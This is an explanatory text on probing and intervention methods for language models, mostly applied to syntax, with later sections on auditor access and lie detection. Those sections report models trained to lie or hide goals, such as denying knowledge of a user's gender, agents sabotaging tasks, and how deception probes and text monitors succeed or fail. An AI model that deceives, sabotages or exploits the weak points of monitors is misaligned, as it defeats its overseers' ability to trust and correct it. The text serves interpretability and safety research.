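| Structural probe | Parsed sentences | One run per sentence, then training for each layer |
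| Attention analysis | None to read the weights, but parsed sentences to score the heads | One run per sentence |
| Intervention | Sentences with a known correct output | One run for each change |

Scoring BLiMP's 67,000 sentence pairs with a decoder takes 134,000 runs on short sentences and no training. An intervention study can need far more runs per sentence. Replacing the hidden state of each of six tokens at each of 32 layers, one at a time, takes 192 runs for the cabinet sentence.

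Agarwal and colleagues needed up to four days to train structural probes for the largest models on a single graphics processor (GPU). They trained on 39,831 sentences from the Penn Treebank and used another 1,700 to decide when to stop. Training could go through the data up to 300 times, but stopped early if there was no improvement for 50 rounds.

Most of that work comes from repeating the training at every layer. A model with 32 layers needs 32 structural probes and, in the study by Agarwal and colleagues, another 32 head-word probes. If each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, a structural probe's matrix has about a million entries (256 × 4,096), while the orthogonal probe's full 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has nearly 17 million. Agarwal and colleagues had limited computing resources, so they trained the orthogonal probe only at the layer where the structural probe had done best.

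Stanza, a parsing program, labelled the treebank sentences with Universal Dependencies. This is much cheaper than paying linguists, but the probe then learns the parser's mistakes along with its correct trees. No equally reliable program exists for a property such as deception, and labelling can easily cost more than computing.

Storage is manageable for most studies of grammar. The training part of the Penn Treebank has about 950,000 words, and the hidden states for that text from one layer of such a model take up about 8 gigabytes, or somewhat more if the tokenizer splits many words.

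Model size is a bigger obstacle. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 gigabytes and fit on one of the 48-gigabyte GPUs that Agarwal and colleagues used. The largest model in the study by Song and colleagues has 405 billion parameters, so its weights take up 810 gigabytes and would fill 17 such GPUs. For many university groups, an API may therefore be the only affordable way to study the largest models, even when the weights are public.

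### Access for outside auditors

Limited access matters more when outsiders are checking whether a model is safe to release. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who see only inputs and outputs can miss serious problems. A black-box test reveals only the failures the tester happens to trigger, and rare inputs may trigger others. With access to the internals, auditors can use gradients to search for such inputs, examine hidden states, and fine-tune the model to see whether it has abilities that its usual training only suppresses. Casper and colleagues also ask for "outside-the-box" access, meaning documentation, information about the training data and the results of the company's own tests.

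Companies object to sharing a model's weights because a leaked copy can't be recalled, and whoever has it can remove the safeguards. The weights also reveal trade secrets, such as the model's size and design. Even limited access through an API can reveal some of this. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues showed that they could recover the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than 20 dollars by combining log-probabilities with the logit bias. Companies therefore have a security reason to restrict log-probabilities, although the same restrictions prevent harmless grammar tests.

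Casper and colleagues reply that auditors don't need to take a copy of the weights. A company could let them run their analyses remotely without seeing the parameters, or bring them into a secure room on its premises, with legal duties of confidentiality like those of financial auditors. This seems workable for the methods compared here. To train a probe for subject number, for example, an auditor needs hidden states and labels but never has to copy the model. Google's researchers had this kind of internal access as employees when they probed Gemini's hidden states. The harder question is how much freedom an auditor would have, since a company that chooses the available layers and prompts also influences what the auditor can find.

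So far, outside evaluators have mostly received better black-box access than the public API offers. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let it read the model's reasoning, which ordinary users can't see in full. In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on tests of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's filters for cyberattack requests switched off. Neither arrangement provides access to hidden states.

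That month, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) by committing the company to embedded third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Embedded evaluators could run probes and interventions without the weights leaving the company, if their agreements cover the model's internal states as well as conversations with it.

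## What the methods show about layers and causes

A researcher with access to a model's internal states can look for the layers that encode a property, usually by training the same kind of probe on every layer and plotting the scores. Most claims that a model handles syntax in its early, middle or late layers come from these layer profiles.

### The pipeline claim

Language-processing software traditionally tagged parts of speech, then parsed the sentence, then worked out who did what to whom (semantic roles), and finally resolved coreference. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) reported that the layers of BERT follow roughly the same order. They probed the 24-layer version for eight properties. Each probe received only the hidden states of the words it had to label, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT.

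A property may be spread over several layers, so they summarised its position in two ways. For one, the probe reads a mixture of all the layers:

mixed state = γ × Σ s_ℓ h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the word's hidden state after layer ℓ, and γ is a scaling factor. The weights s_ℓ add up to 1, and the probe learns them in training. The average layer, or centre of gravity, is then:

centre of gravity = Σ ℓ × s_ℓ

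A probe that puts 0.2 of its weight on layer 4, 0.5 on layer 6 and 0.3 on layer 10 has a centre of gravity of 6.8.

The other summary uses a series of probes. The first sees only the context-free embeddings (layer 0), and each later one can also use the next layer. The expected layer is the average of the layer numbers, weighted by how much each layer improves the score. With invented scores:

| Layers the probe can use | Score | Gain | Layer × gain |
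|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | – | – |
| 0 to 1 | 70 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 to 2 | 85 | 15 | 30 |
| 0 to 3 | 90 | 5 | 15 |
| Sum | | 30 | 55 |

The expected layer is 55 ÷ 30, or about 1.8.

Tenney and colleagues found that information about parts of speech appeared earliest in BERT's layers, followed by phrases, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. Syntactic information was concentrated in a few layers, while semantic information was spread across most of the network. The order was much the same in the 12-layer version of BERT, at similar relative depths.

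However, the two summaries pointed to different parts of the network. For many properties, most of the gains came in layers 1 to 7, but the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. The paper's explanation is that shallow cues are enough to resolve easy cases in early layers, while hard cases need more layers. Individual sentences also did not always follow the order. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "Toronto" as a place. They relabelled it as an organisation (the sports team) only after identifying Toronto as the one being "smoked".

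Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, tested the claim statistically. The expected layer correlated strongly with the pipeline order (r = 0.93), but the centre of gravity correlated only weakly (r = 0.32, p = 0.44). They also object to the expected layer as a measure, because layer numbers give only an order and their average can be meaningless. If a probe gains 24 points at layer 1 and 6 points at layer 20, its expected layer is 4.8, where nothing improved. In the BERT results, the largest gain came within the first four layers for all eight properties, and at the first layer for six. A late expected layer therefore reflects small gains across later layers more than a late start.

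Jawahar and colleagues had earlier placed surface information at the bottom of BERT, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. Niu and colleagues compared the best layer for each of that study's ten tasks with this order, using a rank correlation for which 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.60 with all ten tasks but 0.27 without the two surface tasks, which were to identify a sentence's length and the words in it. Scores often differed very little between layers. For example, the tense probe's score differed by only 0.3 points between layers 6 and 11.

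GridLoc, Niu and colleagues' own probe, learns for each sentence how much to rely on each layer and token position. It gave a similar result, with a correlation of 0.50 for all tasks and 0.13 for syntax and semantics alone. The layers it relied on varied between sentences and, for the same task, between random starts. The pipeline claim is thus fairly well supported for surface information, but weakly supported for the order of syntax and semantics. Niu and colleagues point out that the published data would fit equally well if BERT held all three kinds of information side by side throughout its layers.

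### What a peak means

A broader pattern, that probes recover syntax best from the middle layers, has held up better. Graichen and colleagues found 56 studies that report which layers work best, and the middle layers were the most common answer. They cite 2025 work by Skean and colleagues as agreeing. But the studies typically describe syntactic information as stronger in the middle layers, without claiming it is absent elsewhere, and they draw the line between "middle" and "upper" layers in different places.

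Other properties show different patterns across layers. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1, for a word's lemma (its dictionary form, such as "key" for "keys") and its inflection, which includes number. Linear probes identified the lemma with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in the first layers, but accuracy fell steadily in later layers. For inflection, accuracy stayed between 0.9 and 1.0 at every layer. This is unsurprising because the probe is applied to the inflected word itself, so the result doesn't show at which layer the information that "keys" is plural reaches "cabinet".

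Even a clear peak in probe accuracy shows only where information is easiest to extract. Suppose that in some decoder an attention head at layer 4 copies the plural from "keys" to "cabinet", and a linear probe there is 80% accurate. Layers 5 to 7 strengthen the signal, and accuracy peaks at layer 7 with 95%. A feed-forward network at layer 10 then uses this information to raise the score of "rust". The peak is at layer 7, although the model obtained the information at layer 4 and used it at layer 10.

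A decline after the peak is ambiguous too, because the information may still be there in a form that a linear probe can't read. Li and Subramani found that probes with a hidden layer lost less accuracy on lemmas in later layers than linear probes did.

### Properties that the task doesn't need

A model can also encode information that does not help with its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They selected sentence pairs in which both main subjects were singular, so subject number could not help with the answer. They trained several networks on these pairs and comparison networks on equally many ordinary pairs. Then they probed all of them for subject number, using different target words for training and testing the probes.

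The restriction made little difference. In one recurrent network, the probe scored 78.9% after singular-only training and 81.5% after ordinary training (chance was 50%). In another, it scored slightly higher after singular-only training (79.5% against 78.6%). Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When the first network started from random vectors instead, the probe's scores fell to about 69% both with and without the restriction.

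Only the main subjects had to be singular, so the number of other nouns may still have been useful for the task, which could explain the result. Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment, where the network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, "a" or "b". They inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" was noise, but a probe could still detect it in the network's vectors well above chance. Smaller networks preserved less of this information, which suggests that models keep irrelevant details when they have enough capacity.

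None of these models was a transformer, but the warning about inference applies to any probe. Subject number is obviously useful to a model that predicts English verbs, so the finding is more worrying for properties with no clear connection to the model's task. A probe's failure is somewhat more informative than its success, because a model can't use information that its states don't contain. However, the probe may have failed because it was too simple to extract information that was there.

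### Amnesic probing

One way to test for use is to remove the information and see whether the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with the 12-layer version of BERT, in five steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property, such as part of speech, from the hidden states. Its weights identify the directions in the vector space that it relies on.
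2. Project those directions out of every hidden state.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered states and remove its directions too. Repeat until a classifier does no better than within one point of always guessing the most common label.
4. Let BERT predict words from the altered states and compare its accuracy with the original.
5. Remove the same number of random directions from the original states and measure accuracy again.

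For a direction w of length 1, the projection is:

new state = h − (w · h) w

Suppose a hidden state has two entries, h = (2, 1), and the direction to remove is w = (0.6, 0.8). Then w · h = 2, and the new state is h − 2w = (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). Its dot product with w is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so nothing remains along that direction. The removal must be repeated because another direction may contain the same information.

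The main results come from BERT's last layer. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly, because the words were visible in the input and the model mostly had to reproduce them.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
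| Part of speech, 12 labels | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The probes detected phrase boundaries easily, yet removing that information did not hurt word prediction. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found essentially no correlation between a probe's accuracy and how much removing the property affected word prediction, though six is a small number for such a test.

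The clearest positive result is for the 12 parts of speech. Removing this information lowered accuracy by 32 points, while random removal lowered it by only 4. The result also holds when the word is blanked out, as it was in BERT's training. Accuracy then fell from 57.0% to 33.3%, compared with 54.6% after random removal. The drop was largest for function words. Accuracy on blanked-out determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, while accuracy on nouns fell by only about 9 points. After part-of-speech information was removed, BERT sometimes replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

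Removal also damages other information. BERT's hidden states have 768 entries, so taking out 738 directions for dependency labels leaves almost nothing. Removing random directions instead was nearly as harmful, and equally harmful when words were blanked out (4.7% in both cases). The dependency result is therefore poor evidence that BERT uses dependency labels.

The random control does not fully answer the objection, because a classifier may rely on features that are only correlated with the property, as a word's position in the sentence is with its grammatical function. Elazar and colleagues therefore gave the correct label back to the model, retrained its output step and checked whether its performance recovered. It reached 97.3% with the 12 parts of speech but only 73.8% with dependency labels, so removing the dependency labels had destroyed other information too. Even a full recovery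 would not be conclusive, because the retraining could compensate for other damage.

This method can also miss information that the model uses. It removes only what a linear classifier can find, so the model may still have the information in another form. The model may also have used the information in an earlier layer. For example, removing information about phrase boundaries at the last layer did not harm prediction, but removing it around the middle of the network did some harm when words in the input were blanked out.

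Elazar and colleagues also used this approach to check layer profiles. For blanked-out words, parts of speech were easiest to extract towards the last layers, but removing them did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12. For visible words, probes identified parts of speech with more than 80% accuracy at every layer, and removal did the most damage at layer 11, where it caused a 41-point drop. These results conflict with the pipeline, which places parts of speech in early layers, although Tenney and colleagues reported mainly on the larger BERT.

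The peak at layer 11 also calls for caution, because it may partly reflect how few layers follow it. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, later layers largely restored it. After a removal at layer 11, only one layer is left to do so.

### Counterfactual edits and activation patching

Another approach changes the information instead of removing it. A counterfactual edit produces two inputs that differ in one feature, here the number of the subject:

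- "The key to the cabinet", which calls for "rusts"
- "The keys to the cabinet", which calls for "rust"

Both of these openings are grammatical, whereas only one sentence in a BLiMP pair is. If the edit changes the model's choice of verb, the subject's number caused the change, because everything else is the same. The edit alone doesn't show which internal states were involved.

Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information in a hidden state. The researcher runs the plural opening and saves its hidden states, then runs the singular opening, replaces the hidden state at one token and one layer with the saved one, and lets the run continue normally. If the model now prefers "rust", the saved state contained the plural information and the model used it.

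Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, measure the effect as a log odds-ratio. For this example:

effect = ln [ P(rusts) ÷ P(rust) before the patch × P(rust) ÷ P(rusts) after the patch ]

Suppose the singular opening gives "rusts" a probability of 0.004 and "rust" 0.001, and the plural opening gives the reverse. A patch that raises "rust" to 0.003 and lowers "rusts" to 0.001 has an effect of ln(4 × 3) = 2.48. A complete switch to the plural opening's preferences would score ln(4 × 4) = 2.77, and a patch with no effect scores 0. Repeating this for every token and layer gives a map, such as this invented one for a decoder with 24 layers:

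| Position of the patch | After layer 1 | After layer 12 | After layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| key/keys | 2.7 | 1.1 | 0 |
| to | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| cabinet | 0.1 | 1.3 | 2.77 |

Some of these values follow from the architecture. "The" comes before the edited word, so its hidden states are identical in both runs. After the last layer, the prediction depends only on the hidden state at "cabinet", so a patch there transfers the whole preference and a patch anywhere else has no effect. The informative values are in between, and they show at which layers information about the plural moves from the subject to the end of the text.

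Decoders do show such a shift. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) patched models including OLMo-2-13B as they completed a passive sentence with the right noun. The patch worked at the subject in early layers and at the final token in late layers. Ferrando and Costa-jussà similarly located subject number in Gemma 2B.

A whole hidden state contains much more than number, so a patch doesn't identify which part of it matters. Arora and colleagues swap only the component along a single direction a, of length 1:

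new state = h₁ + (a · h₂ − a · h₁) a

Here h₁ comes from the run being changed and h₂ from the other run. If the direction comes from a probing classifier, the intervention directly tests whether the model uses what the probe found.

Their benchmark has 29 tasks, one of which pairs "The author near the senators" with "The authors near the senators". For each task, they looked for directions using 400 examples and tested them on another 100. These are the average effects for the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, taking the best position in each layer:

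| Source of the direction | Effect | Effect adjusted for a control task |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between the class averages | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Distributed alignment search ranked first, as expected, because it trains the direction to change the output as much as possible. It can also make the model produce arbitrary outputs. The control task measures this ability, and when the scores are adjusted for it, the linear probe scored higher in every model with at least 160 million parameters.

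So the model uses what simple probes find, at least in these tasks. An effect of 3.42 means the swap shifted the odds between the two continuations by a factor of about 30. But the directions from linear discriminant analysis, also a standard way to build a classifier, had almost no effect. Two classifiers trained on the same states can therefore find directions that differ greatly in how much the model relies on them.

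Recent studies of agreement apply the same logic to smaller parts of the model. Solinsky and Pakhomov traced the plural in Pythia-70M through three kinds of feature: one that marks plural nouns, one that marks the plural subject of the main clause, and one that marks the need for a plural verb. They found similar results in Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b, so the evidence that models mark the plural and treat the singular as a default no longer comes from one very small model alone.

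*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) patches the output of one attention head at a time, using prompts that differ in the subject pronoun, and compares which heads matter across languages. Patching in this way is more specific than head pruning, which shows whether a head matters but not whether it carries information about the subject.

The results of patching experiments depend heavily on the choice of sentences and verbs. *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses pairs like "The song the ministers admire" and "The songs the ministers admire", where an attractor, "ministers", stands between the subject and the missing verb. It adds up the probabilities of about 1,100 singular and plural verb pairs, so the result doesn't depend only on how the model treats "is" and "are". With a single pair, a patch could look effective because it made one of the two verbs more likely for a reason unrelated to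 agreement.

Experiments of this kind are still the exception, making up the 19% of studies in the review by Graichen and colleagues that use interventions.

### Behavioural tests during training

A behavioural test can't locate anything inside a model, because every layer contributes to the output it measures. But interventions still need such tests. The log odds-ratio compares two verbs, much like a minimal pair, and so does any measure of whether a patch flipped the verb. If the model already chooses the wrong verb before the patch, there is no correct behaviour to explain.

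Behavioural tests can also show when a model learns something, if the developers release training checkpoints. Scoring each type of test sentence separately helps. For example, an early checkpoint that matches every verb to the nearest noun might score 95% on sentences without an attractor and 10% on those with one. If the test contains equal numbers of both, the average is 52.5%, hardly better than guessing, even though the model has learned a definite (and wrong) rule.

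*Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) examines agreement during training in this way. It cites an earlier finding that models take longer to reach their best performance on sentences with an attractor. This delay, together with the models' errors on such sentences, may mean that they rely on narrower cues either before they use a general rule for agreement or instead of using one, but the scores alone can't show which.

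Running a probe on the same checkpoints narrows the possibilities. If a probe can read the subject's number from "cabinet" long before the model learns to choose the right verb, the information was probably present before the model could use it. If the probe's accuracy and the model's verb choice improve together, they may be connected, or both may result from more training.

Only intervening at each checkpoint tests the connection. Arora and colleagues did this for a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, on negative polarity items and on sentences in which a word like "what" stands for a missing phrase. In both cases the model moved the information through several positions before using it, and it learned the mechanism in distinct stages early in training rather than gradually. Behavioural scores could have shown when the model improved, but not the intermediate steps.

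## What happens when the methods are applied to the same models

Agarwal and colleagues tested 32 open-weight models and found almost no relationship between how well a structural probe recovers syntax trees from a model and how well that model does on grammar tests. Studies of factual knowledge and of lying have also found gaps between what probes read from a model's hidden states and what the model writes, but the gaps have different causes.

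### Syntax probes against BLiMP

The 32 models were 21 decoders, seven encoders and four encoder–decoders. Agarwal and colleagues trained structural, orthogonal and head-word probes on each model and chose the layers by the probes' results on the Penn Treebank. They then applied the probes to the acceptable sentence of every BLiMP pair and fitted a straight line through the models' results:

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score + error

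The slope β₁ is the change in accuracy associated with one extra point of probe score. The adjusted R² is the share of variation in accuracy that the line explains, reduced to account for the number of predictors, so it can be slightly negative.

A model with better hidden states in general could do well on both measures for reasons unrelated to syntax. The study therefore trained a control probe on a task that doesn't involve syntax, which was to predict the distance between two words with the same part of speech in GloVe, an older set of word vectors that ignores context. To check that the control probe also ignored context, the study used GPT-4o to write ten varied sentences for each of 500 words. A word's hidden states differed between its ten sentences, but almost no difference remained after the probe's transformation.

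| Probe | Slope | p | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control, at the structural probe's layers | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
| Control, at the head-word probe's layers | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.117 |

None of the syntax probes reliably predicted BLiMP accuracy. In the structural probe's regression, a ten-point increase in UUAS corresponded to an increase of only 1.3 points in accuracy. The only significant predictor reported was a control probe, and its slope was close to zero.

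The researchers then repeated the regressions for each of BLiMP's 13 phenomena, correcting for the number of tests. Only anaphor agreement ("Many girls insulted themselves", not "herself") gave a significant result. The structural probe had a slope of 0.165 there (p = 0.019, adjusted R² 0.268) and the orthogonal probe did slightly better, but the head-word probe had no predictive power. For subject–verb agreement, where the link between two words should matter most, the structural probe's slope was slightly negative and far from significant.

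Agarwal and colleagues distrust the anaphor result because the control probe similarly predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms (p = 0.009, adjusted R² 0.299), although distances between GloVe vectors have no obvious connection with those forms. If an irrelevant probe can predict accuracy on one phenomenon, a syntax probe could do so without being relevant either. This argument is indirect, since adding the control probe to the anaphor regression left the structural probe's slope almost unchanged. A better reason for doubt is that the structural probe had no comparable result for the other 12 phenomena.

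### One edge at a time

Averaging over whole trees could hide a relationship that holds for the edge that matters, so Agarwal and colleagues picked four difficult sets of BLiMP pairs and defined a critical edge for each. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", it is the edge between "prints" and "aggravate". Two of the sets test agreement. The other two test sentences where a word like "what" stands for a missing object, and the critical edge joins that word to its verb. After removing sentences whose parse lacks the critical edge, they had 236 and 345 pairs in the agreement sets and 972 and 885 in the other two.

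Each sentence pair was scored on whether the probe found the edge and whether the model preferred the acceptable sentence. In three of the four sets, these two results differed in about 40 to 60% of pairs for most models.

That mismatch rate is roughly what we would expect if the two outcomes were unrelated. If a probe finds the edge in 70% of sentences and the model gets 60% of pairs right, independent outcomes would differ in 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 46% of cases. But the raw rate also depends on difficulty. If both were right 95% of the time, independent outcomes would differ in fewer than 10% of cases, which would look like good agreement. The study found more mismatches on harder sets, but lower accuracy alone could explain that. A measure that corrects for chance, such as Cohen's kappa, would have been more informative.

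The last test compared sentences within each model. If clear syntax trees help a model judge grammar, UUAS should be higher on the pairs it gets right than on those it gets wrong. Only 8 of BLiMP's 67 sets had a significant difference in that direction in at least five of the 32 models. However, sentences from the same template have similar trees, so UUAS may not vary enough within a set to reveal a difference.

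### Is behavioural testing the gold standard?

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that targeted evaluations such as BLiMP remain the gold standard for syntactic knowledge. This is hard to dispute as practical advice, because a probe's score is a poor substitute for directly testing whether a model gets agreement right. But they used BLiMP accuracy as the outcome to predict, so their study could not have revealed faults in BLiMP itself. Behavioural tests also give conflicting results, as Song and colleagues found when they compared prompted answers with direct probabilities.

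The results also don't rule out a moderate relationship, although they are evidence against a strong one. The 32 models come from 13 families, and models in the same family, such as the four sizes of GPT-2, are far from independent. The structural probe's slope and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.30. At the upper end, a model with a UUAS ten points higher would be about three points more accurate on average. When the phenomena are tested individually, the strongest of the 13 correlations has to reach about 0.5 to be significant after correction. Binding and negative polarity items had slopes of about 0.4 and were not significant.

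Agarwal and colleagues note that the models' BLiMP scores were too close together for the head-word probe to predict them. They tested only English and expect probes to fail in other languages too. They may be right, but other languages would be a better test. MultiBLiMP scores, for example, are lower in less common languages, which leaves more variation to predict.

Even a perfect experiment might find little correlation between UUAS and BLiMP accuracy, because UUAS covers the whole tree while a minimal pair tests a single preference. Agreement also depends on the subject's number, which a structural probe doesn't measure. A model could also store the tree in a form that no linear map can extract, and so score badly on the probe but well on BLiMP.

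The review by Graichen and colleagues shows a similar mismatch across the wider literature, where behavioural scores vary by phenomenon but the success rate of probing studies, 85% overall, barely changes. But the reviewers coded each probing study only as having recovered the information, found mixed results or failed. Probes with accuracies of 95% and 75% could both count as successes, so the coding may hide differences in accuracy between phenomena. The reviewers also warn that publication bias towards positive results may have raised the overall success rate.

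### Asking for facts and probing for truth

With facts, the comparison is more direct, because the probe and the model can answer the same question. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared two ways of getting answers from GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two older decoders. One was to compare the probabilities of the possible answers. The other was to train a linear probe on the last layer to classify question–answer pairs as correct or incorrect. They also tried a weighted average of the two:

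P(combined) = λ × P(probe) + (1 − λ) × P(model)

The figures are percentages of correct answers. A dash means that the combination did not beat the probe.

| Dataset | Model | Model's answer | Probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, yes/no questions | GPT2-XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | – |
| | GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ, science exam questions | GPT2-XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| | GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
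| CREAK, true and false claims | GPT2-XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | – |
| | GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

The probe was always more accurate than the model, and some earlier researchers had interpreted such results as models "lying" about what they know. Liu and colleagues compared the confidence of the probe and the model when they disagreed. The lying interpretation requires cases where the probe is confidently right and the model confidently wrong. These were common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. Elsewhere, the model was often confidently wrong while the probe was uncertain, so the probe's advantage came from better-calibrated confidence rather than from having correct answers that the model lacked. On BoolQ and SciQ, the model was right and the probe wrong almost as often as the reverse, which is why combining them helped on SciQ.

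Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, set a stricter test for hidden knowledge. They define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well it ranks the possible answers:

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer

The score can come from the probability that the model writes the answer, with or without an adjustment for length, or from the probability that it replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. These are external measures, because they use only output probabilities. The internal measure is a linear probe on the hidden states. If the probe ranks answers better than any external measure, the model has hidden knowledge. One of their examples is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. These are some of the scores from Gemma 2 9B:

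| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The full study covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and another language model marked them. The probe beat every external measure for all three models and all four kinds of fact. Its average K was 40% higher than that of the best external measure, but the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above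 every wrong one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts.

However, the probe had the advantage of training on about 2,000 other questions about the same four kinds of fact, while the external measures had no training. The definition also requires the probe to beat every possible external measure, but the study tried only three. Asking the model to check an answer was the best of the three in all cases, and that question accounts for Llama's small gap. A better question might well narrow the gap for the other models too.

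The hidden knowledge is hard to use. Average accuracy rose from 21.2% for the model's default answer to 23.7% when the probe chose among the 1,000 sampled answers. Choosing the most probable answer gave 22.3% without the probe. The probe would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had been added wherever the model failed to produce it.

### Detecting lies from outside and inside

Lie detectors are the most practical test of what internal access adds, because a monitor that uses only text also works on closed models. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compares probes with text monitors given only an AI agent's actions, on two sabotage tests. The probes reached an AUROC of 98.7% on SHADE-Arena and 98.0% on BashArena, against 97.7% and 97.6% for the best of these text monitors. The advantage is small, presumably because sabotage usually leaves traces in the agent's actions. Probes help more when the text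 contains no clue. In one such test, they distinguished transcripts containing a model's true hidden goal from transcripts with other goals, with an AUROC of up to 99.7%.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits of four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, giving a lie detector more access at each step. The detector first received only the reply, then also the word probabilities, and then the hidden layers one at a time, starting from the output end. They also varied the number of queries from 100 to 3,000 and the detector's size from 1,200 to 30,000 parameters. Access to the first hidden layer added was crucial, while more data and larger detectors helped modestly. For kinds of lie missing from the training data, deeper access did not always help, but a larger detector still did.

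The main weakness of deception probes is that they transfer poorly to new kinds of lie. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained seven types of probe and tested them on four sets of lies told by a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The table gives AUROCs for an ordinary linear probe about two-thirds of the way through the model. The last column is for a probe trained on half of the same set, using hidden states after the question "Was your last response deceptive?"

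| Lie | Transferred probe | Probe trained on the same set |
|---|---|---|
| A false claim about itself, such as being human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| A wrong answer to a question in a harmful context | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous task | 0.13 | 0.95 |

A score of 0.13 is much worse than chance: the probe gave the honest reply the higher deception score in 87% of pairs. The hidden states therefore separate the two kinds of reply, but the direction the probe learned points the wrong way. The probe may have learned to detect harmful content, which is more likely in an honest answer to a question about hazards. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) similarly finds that deception probes pick up spurious correlations from their training data. The high scores in the last column may partly reflect such cues, since each probe was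 tested on the kind of material it had learned from.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) ran the same tests on four lie detectors with different kinds of access to the model. One was a language model that read the tested model's written reasoning. Another used only the log-probabilities of yes/no answers to unrelated follow-up questions. The other two were probes on hidden states, including a new one trained on the model's states after it was asked whether it had lied.

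When 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters were prompted to lie, all four detectors did better on the more capable models. The researchers then trained 13 models to hide something. One of them translates "I went" into French with the feminine "allée" because its reasoning treats the user as a woman, but it denies knowing the user's gender. The scores are balanced accuracies, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared, so 0.5 is chance. Median scores for the log-probability detector and the probes fell from 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies to 0.50–0.65 on trained ones. The new probe retained the most signal of these. The detector that reads the reasoning scored 0.82.

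This does not establish that reading text works better than reading hidden states. Cooney and colleagues verified the models' hidden beliefs by looking for them in the written reasoning, so they kept only models that reveal their beliefs there. A model that also hid its aims in its reasoning would be a harder case.

### Attention against hidden states

Clark and colleagues' attention parser and Hewitt and Manning's structural probe both recovered syntax trees from BERT-base, but their scores can't be used to rank the two methods because only the parser had to identify which of two linked words is the head. A direct comparison of attention with hidden states would derive trees from both in the same model and score them in the same way.

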